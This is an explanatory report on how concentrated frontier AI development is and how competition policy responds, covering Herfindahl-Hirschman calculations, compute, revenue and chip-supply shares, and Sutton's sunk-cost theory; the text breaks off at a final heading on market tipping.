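# Concentration in frontier AI development and the response of competition policy

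## What are frontier labs, market concentration and competition policy?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, says on its data page *Leading AI companies* that only "a handful" of companies and research labs build the most powerful systems. Economists call a market concentrated when a few firms account for most of its sales, output or capacity. Competition policy, usually called antitrust in the United States, is the law and enforcement that governments use to stop firms from suppressing rivalry, and concentration is one reason enforcers examine a market more closely. Alongside competition policy, government bodies now test some frontier models before release, often under voluntary agreements, and most of the labs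 that sign are large.

### How a frontier model is made

A general-purpose model is a neural network, a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input into an output. A training procedure adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the model's errors on examples. Developing a model requires data, skilled staff and compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips in data centres. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how the mix of these resources changes from one stage of development to the next.

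Developers first collect training data, much of it from the internet, and clean it by removing duplicates and harmful material. People also label some of the examples by hand, which takes a great deal of labour. During pretraining, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next piece of a text and picks up grammar and facts in the process. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a shortage of compute or data is most limiting at this stage. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is awkward to use.

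Further training, or post-training, makes the base model useful. Developers train it on selected examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as labour-intensive and only moderately compute-intensive, but it can take a lot of compute even at a company well behind the leaders. *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026) gives figures for Beam, a model that the American start-up Reflection announced in October 2026. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It then used about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

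Running a finished model for users, called inference, takes compute for every question, and more when the model works through intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used roughly half its compute for research and training and half to serve its users, who number around a billion. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. The cost of one successful run is therefore a poor guide to the cost of operating a frontier lab. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a newcomer whose model turns out well must then find the chips to serve it.

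Distillation is a cheaper way to develop a capable model. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples, and the student can acquire much of the teacher's skill. But somebody has to build the teacher first, so distillation spreads frontier capabilities faster than it advances them.

### Frontier labs, smaller developers and open weights

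No official list of frontier labs exists, and whether a company near the edge is included depends on who is counting and when. Epoch AI defines the frontier by compute, which put five developers in it at the end of 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Olson (2026), in *A powerful new model from startup Reflection is set to shake up*, a report for the news site Axios, wrote of a "Big Three" of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) used a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. The ranking's top tier in March 2026 held six companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek of China but not Meta.

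The labs also differ in how much hardware they own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to parent companies that own enormous numbers of chips. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, rents part of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Several of the five competitors are therefore also one another's suppliers or customers.

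A smaller developer here means a company or non-profit that trains its own general-purpose models with far less computing power and money than the frontier labs. Examples include Reflection, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. Two former Google DeepMind researchers founded Reflection in 2024, and it rents servers from SpaceX and the cloud company Nebius. Chinese examples include DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), Zhipu (also called Z.ai, maker of the GLM models) and MiniMax. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is harder to classify because it is a very large company whose models compete with those of much smaller ones.

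Many smaller developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can reach a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through its developer's own or licensed services. Any firm with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model and compete on price, even with the company that trained it. Open weights also raise safety concerns because a developer cannot recall them after release, and users can remove safeguards more easily and run the model unmonitored.

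Open-weight releases disclose less than fully open-source ones, which would let others see how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. On one capability index that Mozilla cites, the top four models on September 1, 2026 were closed, and the next four were open-weight or due to become so.

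### Market concentration and how to measure it

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. One takes each firm's share of the market in per cent, squares it and adds up the squares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Suppose that an invented market has four firms, with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Its HHI is

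40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight: the leader has two-fifths of this market but accounts for more than half of the index.

The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the section on concentration in the 2023 US merger guidelines, classes any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so the invented market easily qualifies. The 2023 guidelines restored the 1,800 threshold, which US enforcers had used from 1982 until they raised it to 2,500 in 2010. The 1,800 threshold still stands. In February 2025, under a new chairman, the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which shares merger enforcement with the Department of Justice) announced that it would keep the guidelines. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a legal guide last updated in July 2026, still treats them as current.

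For a merger, the change in the index counts as well as its level. When firms with shares *a* and *b* combine, the HHI rises by (*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*. If the firms with 20 and 10 per cent merged, the rise would be 400 points. Under the guidelines, a rise of more than 100 in a highly concentrated market creates a presumption that the merger is unlawful, which the firms must then rebut with evidence. If the market leader instead bought a start-up with 1 per cent of sales, the rise would be 2 × 40 × 1 = 80 and the presumption would not apply. Buying a start-up with gifted staff and a promising model but no sales would not change the index. Enforcers can still challenge such a purchase, but they cannot rely on the HHI and have to argue from the start-up's future importance.

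Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Olson reports that open-weight models have at times taken most of the usage on platforms that offer many models, but account for a small proportion of use by large businesses, where spending is far higher. An index calculated for one setting would be a poor guide to the other. With *n* firms, the HHI cannot fall below 10,000/*n*, its value when all shares are equal, so five firms have an HHI of at least 2,000. Anyone who defines the market as "frontier models" and counts five labs has therefore classed it as highly concentrated before measuring any shares.

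### Why concentration is not the same as market power

Market power is a firm's ability to profitably keep its prices above the competitive level or its quality below it. A high HHI is a reason to suspect market power but does not measure it, because markets with the same distribution of shares can have very different prices.

Two textbook models imply different profit margins at the same level of concentration. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's model, each firm chooses how much to produce. The average profit margin, weighted by market share, then equals the HHI (with shares written as fractions) divided by the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. The invented market has an HHI of 0.30 in that form, so with an elasticity of 2 the average margin is 15 per cent of the price. In Joseph Bertrand's model, firms with identical products and costs,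 and enough capacity to serve everyone, undercut one another until the margin is zero, even if there are only two.

Frontier AI has some features that encourage price-cutting and others that discourage it. Four companies stood within 25 points of one another in the ranking that Stanford HAI used. On the usual formula for such ratings, a 25-point lead means that users prefer the stronger model only about 54 times in 100. Companies with such closely matched products have reason to cut prices. But chips are scarce, and a lab can't take over its rivals' customers without enough chips to serve them, so it has less to gain from cutting prices.

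A concentrated market may also be open to new competitors. In 1982 the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that even a monopolist must charge competitive prices if a newcomer could enter quickly, undercut it and leave without loss. They called such markets contestable. Frontier AI meets this strict condition only partly, at best. A newcomer can rent chips on a short contract and then return them, but it cannot recover what it spent on training a model that disappoints. Such costs are barriers to entry, meaning obstacles that protect existing firms from new ones.

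Lawyers have a similar dispute. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the US Supreme Court held that a merger giving one firm 30 per cent or more of a market is presumptively unlawful. The Federalist Society's *Revisiting Philadelphia National Bank* (2026), which announces a debate on the case, summarises both sides. Defenders value the presumption as a predictable and efficient way to catch harmful mergers, while critics think it relies on outdated economics and puts a heavy burden on businesses on thin evidence. Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, found that rules using only the change in the HHI may detect price increases from mergers better than the 2023 guidelines do, which is a criticism of the thresholds more than of the index. When the Congressional Research Service (2024) reviewed the guidelines, it was still unsettled how much weight courts would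 give to market structure alone.

### The three tools of competition policy

Rules against collusion and abuse govern how firms behave. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits monopolisation and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as price-fixing between rivals. A firm does not break either rule just by being large, and the authority must prove its case. In November 2025, a federal judge ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta holds a monopoly in social media. Chambers notes that the FTC has appealed.

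Merger control lets authorities stop harmful deals before they happen. The Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, and the parties to many deals worth more than $133.9 million must notify the FTC and the Department of Justice and wait, typically 30 days, before closing. The agencies can also investigate smaller deals and completed ones. The European Union has its own system and is rewriting its merger guidelines. The new guidelines were expected to be final by the end of 2026, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

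Some competition authorities can hold certain large platforms to standing obligations without first having to prove an abuse. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes such obligations on companies the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers", and a 2024 law lets the British competition authority write conduct rules for firms with "strategic market status". The United States has no general equivalent.

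### Where voluntary government review comes in

In voluntary government review, a government body tests a model, usually before release, though no law requires the developer to accept. In the United States the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, lists CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and describes the June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for access before release. Review raises a competition question because it may give participating labs a commercial advantage. A bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that government experts have examined, and a lab whose engineers deal regularly with the testers can try to influence future tests. A smaller developer may lack the staff to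 take part, or may not be invited. But review takes time and may expose faults in a lab's model, while a developer that stays out remains legally free to release.

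## How concentrated is frontier AI development?

Frontier AI development is more concentrated by some measures than by others. Several labs have models near the top of the capability rankings, and the five labs with the most computing power together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Sales to businesses are far more concentrated, and have become much more so since 2025.

### How many labs are near the top?

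In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two companies, reported the same score for OpenAI's best model and called the frontier a "two-horse race". The frontier includes more companies if the cut-off is looser. For example, six companies were in the top tier of the user-vote ranking that Stanford HAI used in March 2026. Both rankings omit models that labs keep in-house.

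Concentration has fallen on this measure. According to the news site Analytics Drift's summary of Stanford's index, OpenAI had a clear lead in early 2023. By March 2026 Anthropic led, with xAI, Google and OpenAI close behind.

Counting releases gives a different order. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape*, by Data Party THU, reports that OpenAI released 19 notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7, together about half of the roughly 95 in the index. But this count favors labs that publish many variants over those that publish a few strong models, which may be why Anthropic comes fourth. Reported national totals also differ. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* page lists 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China, while Quartz reported 50 and 30 from the same index.

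One could also rank developers by the compute used to train their largest models. In Our World in Data's chart of Epoch AI's database, the seven models with the most compute all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. But about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. Anthropic may therefore be missing from the top seven only because nobody has a usable estimate for its models.

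### Who uses the compute, and who owns it?

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip at peak speed. It estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. These estimates are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses.

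The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working total at about 16 million, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation. The five labs would have had 38 per cent of that total. If chips took six months, the working total would fall to 12 million and the labs' share would rise to about half. Cloud customers, makers of other kinds of AI, and recommendation systems for advertising and social media use much of the rest.

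Among the five labs, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for compute is about 2,220, not far above the 2,000 that five equal firms would have. If shares are instead calculated from all 16 million working chips, the five labs contribute only about 325 points. The labs are therefore similar in size, and they compete for chips with a much larger group of buyers.

The leaders' share has been growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of all chips sold to date rose from about 6 to 9 per cent. Anthropic is now expanding faster than OpenAI. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter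 of 2026 and OpenAI's growth at threefold a year. In what Epoch AI calls a naive illustration, if the two companies started with 20 per cent of world compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Chip supply would probably constrain them before then.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. The estimates do not cover every owner and compare chips by peak speed, which is an imperfect guide to how useful a chip is in practice.

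### How concentrated are sales?

The fullest breakdown of business spending comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a survey-based report by a venture capital firm. It covers spending on APIs, the interfaces through which a company's own software calls a model, usually for a fee per token. Menlo estimates that Anthropic took 55 per cent of this spending in 2026, OpenAI 31 per cent and Google 9 per cent. The three contribute

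55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

points to the HHI. The remaining 5 per cent would add 25 points if a single firm held it all and almost nothing if many firms shared it, so the index lies between 4,067 and 4,092. That is more than twice the US threshold of 1,800.

In 2025 the same three labs had shares of 40, 27 and 21 per cent, which contribute 2,770 points to the index. All other firms together add at most 144. The index has therefore risen by at least 1,150 points in a year. Anthropic's growth accounts for most of the rise, while Google's loss of more than half its share lowered the index.

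Menlo's estimate of worldwide spending calls for caution because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. The estimate also draws on a survey of nearly 400 decision-makers at American companies, which the polling firm Morning Consult conducted in September 2026 (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*), so it may poorly represent sales in China and Europe.

The HHI moves a good deal when the market is drawn differently:

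| Market | Shares, per cent | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models only, business API spending, 2026 | Anthropic 57.9, OpenAI 32.6, Google 9.5 | about 4,510 |
| All language models, business API spending, 2026 | Anthropic 55, OpenAI 31, Google 9, others 5 | 4,067–4,092 |
| All language models, business API spending, 2025 | Anthropic 40, OpenAI 27, Google 21, others 12 | 2,770–2,914 |
| Coding tools, 2026 | Leader over 50, leader and runner-up together 70, others 30 | at least 2,900 |
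| All generative AI, August 2026 | Anthropic about 32.5, OpenAI about 20, others 47.5 | at least 1,460 |

For frontier models only, the calculation excludes the smaller developers' 5 per cent and divides each remaining lab's share by 0.95. It treats API sales by Meta and SpaceXAI as negligible. The exclusion adds a little over 400 points, a modest change because the smaller developers had so few sales.

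The coding figure is a lower bound. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports that two companies hold 70 per cent of the market for coding tools and that one of them has the majority. If the leader had 50 per cent and the runner-up 20, they would contribute 2,500 + 400 = 2,900 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. A split of 60 and 10 would give 3,700. Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of the labs' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while everyone else's grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. This raised the labs' share from under a quarter to about 70 per cent. Many independent coding tools also run on the labs' models, so the labs receive part of what customers pay for rival tools.

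The broadest market includes everything that people and companies pay for generative AI, from chatbots to specialised applications. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that this market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026. Anthropic was then earning at a rate of about $65 billion a year and OpenAI at over $40 billion. Their shares contribute roughly 1,460 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and the true index is higher by an unknown amount because Google, Microsoft and others share the rest of the market. A defence lawyer would prefer this broad definition, but it groups together products that can't replace each other. A company that needs a model to write software can't use an image generator instead.

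### Revenue by company

Like Menlo's survey, company revenues show two firms far ahead. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a company filing that put Anthropic's annual revenue run rate at $81 billion by November 2026. OpenAI's was nearing $70 billion in late September, according to sources cited in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). A run rate extrapolates revenue from a recent month or quarter to a full year, so it can overstate what a company will earn if growth slows and understate it if growth continues.

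The next tier of developers earns much less. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports revenue estimates by the research firm Rhodium Group for six Chinese developers: $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion for Moonshot, $0.8 billion for MiniMax and $0.5 billion for DeepSeek. Rhodium put Anthropic at $65 billion and OpenAI at $40 billion. The HHI for these eight companies is about 4,390, and the six Chinese firms contribute only 20 points of that. Adding Google, which is missing from the list, would lower the index.

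Accounting rules distort the revenue comparison between the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, while OpenAI books only the part the cloud provider passes on. You and Bye note that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's. The difference probably exaggerates Anthropic's lead over OpenAI more than it exaggerates the two companies' lead over everyone else.

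Over a longer period, OpenAI and Anthropic have become more equal in revenue. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had about 85 per cent of their combined revenue. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic's sales passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026. By November, Anthropic had about 54 per cent of the combined revenue. Customers had one dominant seller in 2024 and now have two large ones. But Menlo Ventures estimates that the frontier labs' combined share of business spending on AI rose from 50 per cent in 2025 to 69 per cent in 2026. Whether concentration has risen or fallen therefore depends on whether it is measured by the share of the top firm or of the top three.

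### Why usage gives a different answer

Smaller developers have a far larger share of usage than of revenue. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens that passed through its service, which gives software developers access to models from dozens of labs. Open-weight models handled 78 per cent of the tokens in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 31 per cent a year earlier, but closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of the spending.

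*China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, also uses OpenRouter data. It puts DeepSeek's share of tokens at 17.6 per cent, ahead of Anthropic, with 15.4 per cent, and every other American lab. Meta, whose Llama models once led the open-weight field, has less than 1 per cent. But customers use OpenRouter to switch easily between models, so they are unusually ready to try a cheap one. The data also exclude direct use of ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots.

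Among American businesses, the open-weight share is much lower, at 19 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of spending, according to Menlo's figures in 岳's report. The spending share is smaller because open-weight models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with about $0.70 for closed ones. At those prices, for every 100 million tokens, businesses would spend $2.47 on 19 million open-weight tokens and $56.70 on 81 million closed ones, which puts the open-weight share of spending at about 4 per cent. Over the past year, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11 to 19 per cent, while the share of spending fell from 6 to 4 per cent.

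Even that 4 per cent overstates what the developers earn, because rival hosts take part of the money. In *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, 张 reports an Epoch AI estimate that only about 8 per cent of customer spending on DeepSeek's models goes to DeepSeek.

The ranking changes again when companies name the supplier they mainly build on. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey by the news site VentureBeat about platforms for running AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Of 162 companies that named a primary platform, 33 per cent chose OpenAI's, 24 per cent Google's and 11 per cent Anthropic's. These three shares alone contribute about 1,770 points to an HHI, close to the 1,800 threshold, and the other third of the answers would add more. Anthropic is well behind Google here, although it has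 six times Google's share of API spending in Menlo's data. The survey counts small firms and heavy users equally, and a company can build on one supplier's platform while buying most of its tokens from another.

No comparable market shares exist for consumer use. 张 gives about 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and, in China, about 380 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao, 170 million for Alibaba's Qwen app and 130 million for DeepSeek. These counts can't be converted into market shares because some are weekly and others monthly, and many people use more than one chatbot. Only about 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid for it in 2025.

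### How much of the investment goes to the largest labs?

Private investment in AI grew by 127.5 per cent in 2025 and made up 60 per cent of all corporate AI investment, according to Stanford HAI. Corsummit, a site that summarises the Stanford index, gives the corporate total as $581 billion, which puts private investment at about $350 billion. Nearly half of that went to generative AI. The private labs' share was smaller, because the category also includes start-ups that build applications on other companies' models. Funding for generative AI more than tripled in 2025, so its share of private investment in 2024 was at most slightly more than a third.

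OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single deal in 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion, according to SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue*. That is about 35 per cent of all private AI investment in 2025. OpenAI's share of 2026 investment may be much smaller, because total investment may be far higher that year.

Private investment in AI companies is also a poor measure of what the labs can spend, because it excludes the company profits and borrowing that Google and Meta use to fund their labs. It also excludes money that Anthropic raises on the stock market, where it was listed by late November 2026. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates US data-centre investment at around $800 billion in 2026 and Chinese spending on AI infrastructure at $139 billion. Much of the US investment comes from the large cloud companies that supply the labs.

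### Chips, chip manufacture and cloud services

The market that supplies the labs with chips is also concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Corsummit's summary of the Stanford index. That share alone puts the HHI for AI chips above 60² = 3,600. Google and Amazon design the main alternatives, but both are also Nvidia customers. Google's chips, called TPUs, make up most of its own stock, and Anthropic relies on Amazon's Trainium chips. Nvidia in turn has depended on four or five customers for about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI, which draws on the company's disclosures.

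Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them for all three. TSMC gets the machines that print its most advanced circuits from a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML. A lab that switches from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs therefore still depends on TSMC. Chinese developers have a partly separate supply, including chips that SMIC makes in China.

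Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67 per cent of business spending on cloud services in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). Together they contribute at least about 1,500 points to the HHI, the total if their shares were equal. Amazon lost two percentage points over the year and Google gained two, so the leaders' shares moved closer together. The figures cover all cloud infrastructure, and specialists such as CoreWeave and Oracle, and now SpaceX, may be more important for AI than for the cloud market as a whole.

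Many of the suppliers also own labs or shares in them. The table draws on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* and its earlier analysis of the labs' compute:

| Lab | Main sources of compute | Ownership ties to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave; has added Amazon and Google | Microsoft owns a stake |
| Anthropic | Rents from Amazon and Google; has added CoreWeave and SpaceX | Amazon and Google own stakes |
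| Google DeepMind | Google's own data centres | Part of Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's own data centres; also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave | Part of Meta |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX's data centres in Memphis | Part of SpaceX |

Some of these ties give suppliers a direct interest in a lab's sales. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has to pay Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue through 2030 and that Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google.

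An ordinary HHI treats Google and Anthropic as unconnected rivals. In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified index that accounts for partial ownership. In Cournot's model, a firm that owns a fraction β of a rival, without controlling it, competes less hard because it loses part of any profit it takes from that rival. If the two firms have market shares *a* and *b*, the index rises by β*ab*. With Menlo's market shares and a hypothetical 10 per cent stake, Google's interest in Anthropic would add 0.1 × 9 × 55, or about 50 points, to an index that already exceeds 4,000.

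The modified index does not measure how much a developer depends on a rival's hardware. For example, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, a data centre xAI built for its own models, and part of a second data centre.

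## Why do a few labs hold the lead?

Cost is the usual explanation for why so few labs lead, but it can't be the whole explanation. A frontier lab has to spend billions of dollars on research and chips before its next model earns anything, and few companies can raise that much. Meta has ample money, and at the end of 2025 its lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic, yet no Meta model was in the top tier of Stanford HAI's ranking a few months later.

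### What does a frontier model cost?

The most careful historical estimates come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They studied 41 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive at the time of its release. For each training run, they counted electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run (its amortised cost), rather than the full price of the chips, because a lab can use the chips again. By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million. The cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Estimates from cloud rental prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate.

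Amortised cost understates how much money a newcomer needs at the start. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised cost of the training run. A lab that rents avoids this outlay, but only if another company has already bought the chips and is willing to rent them out.

On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of a training run's hardware and energy cost, other server components 29 per cent, the network linking the servers 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. For four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, the researchers also counted experiments and staff. Staff costs, including equity, then made up 29 to 49 per cent of the total, hardware 47 to 64 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent.

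Newer figures show how much of the computing bill goes to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The last column multiplies their spending figures by their percentages:

| Company and period | Research compute | Share for final training runs | Cost of final runs |
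|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

Final training runs took well under half of the money at all three companies, although the exact percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's share, for instance, falls to about 12 per cent if its Hailuo video models are excluded. The companies spent the rest on trial runs, artificially generated training data, basic research and models they never released.

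The cost of the most expensive training run has risen more slowly than Cottier and colleagues projected when they expected it to reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's more recent estimates, which show roughly a tenfold rise from GPT-4 to July 2026. That would put the highest cost near $400 million and mean that it has about doubled each year. Growth slowed partly because OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI had previously used about a hundred times more compute with each whole-numbered generation. The highest cost may also be greater than estimated, because many developers no longer publish enough to estimate their costs.

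Total spending has not slowed in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year* puts OpenAI's 2025 research and development costs, including staff, at about $19 billion, against revenue of about $13 billion. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is less than a twentieth of what it spent on them in the third quarter of 2026.

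Strong evidence indicates that staying at the frontier costs billions of dollars a year, although nobody outside the labs knows the cost of a particular model to within a factor of two. This expense will probably remain a barrier to entry, but it protects the leaders only from companies with much less money.

### Economies of scale

A lab pays for research and training once, however many people then use the model. Running the model costs something for every token. If *F* is the fixed cost, *q* the quantity sold and *c* the running cost per unit, then

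average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*.

The first term shrinks as sales grow. Suppose that *F* is $3 billion and that the lab charges $2 per million tokens more than it costs to run the model. To recover *F*, it has to sell

$3 billion ÷ $2 = 1.5 billion lots of a million tokens,

or 1.5 quadrillion tokens. A rival that spent as much but sold a tenth of that would need a margin of $20 per million tokens to break even. One that sold ten times as much would need only 20 cents.

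Actual margins are probably lower than $2 per million tokens, since American businesses pay an average of only about $0.70 per million tokens for closed models. If half of that price were margin, the lab would have to sell about 8.6 quadrillion tokens, nearly three times the total in OpenRouter's data, before its customers switched to a better model. General-purpose models make this easier because the same model can write software, plan a holiday and edit a letter, so one fixed cost supports many products.

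The formula also shows why economies of scale need not leave only one lab. With *F* at $3 billion, growing from 0.15 to 1.5 quadrillion tokens saves $18 per million tokens, while doubling from 15 to 30 quadrillion saves 10 cents. Scale therefore gives a lab a large cost advantage over a small seller but only a slight one over another large lab, and the advantage lasts only as long as its customers stay.

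### Why a bigger market need not have more labs

If the fixed cost *F* were the same in every market, growing demand would make room for more competitors. In Cournot's model, if customers spend a total of *S* whatever the price, each of *n* identical firms earns *S*/*n*² before fixed costs. Firms enter until these earnings just cover *F*, so *n* = √(*S*/*F*). With *S* at $48 billion and *F* at $3 billion a year, the market supports four firms. If spending quadruples to $192 billion, it supports eight.

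The economist John Sutton pointed out in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that firms often choose *F* themselves. A sunk cost is one that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest workable factory, are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them. Others are endogenous, because firms decide how much to spend on research or advertising to make their products more attractive. If buyers reward quality, a better product earns more in a bigger market, so firms have reason to spend more as the market grows.

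Suppose that raising quality by 1 per cent takes γ per cent more fixed spending. In a simple version of Sutton's model, each firm spends on quality until the last dollar brings in just one dollar of profit. This happens when

*F* = (2*S*/γ) × (*n* − 1)²/*n*³.

Entry still continues until *F* = *S*/*n*². Putting the two conditions together gives

(*n* − 1)²/*n* = γ/2,

and *S* has dropped out. If γ is 4.5, the market supports four firms whatever its size. When customers spend $48 billion, each firm spends $3 billion. When they spend $192 billion, each firm spends $12 billion, and there is still no room for a fifth.

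Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink industries in six countries and found that markets for heavily advertised products stayed concentrated even when they were large. Frontier AI has so far followed a similar pattern. There are still around five frontier labs, although the market grew from an estimated $3 billion in 2023 to nearly $200 billion a year by August 2026, and Anthropic's quarterly compute spending is now about ninety times its 2023 rate.

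Three years of evidence from one industry is suggestive but not conclusive. Chip shortages could also have kept the number of labs down, and nobody has a good estimate of γ. Scaling laws are not enough to estimate it, because they relate a model's errors to its compute, while γ also depends on what buyers will pay for fewer errors. Some buyers already prefer a cheap model to the best one, and Sutton's mechanism is weaker in that part of the market.

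The theory also concerns how many labs lead, not which ones, so it gives no reason to expect the same labs to be in front in ten years. Anthropic has already overtaken OpenAI in revenue.

### Will the market tip?

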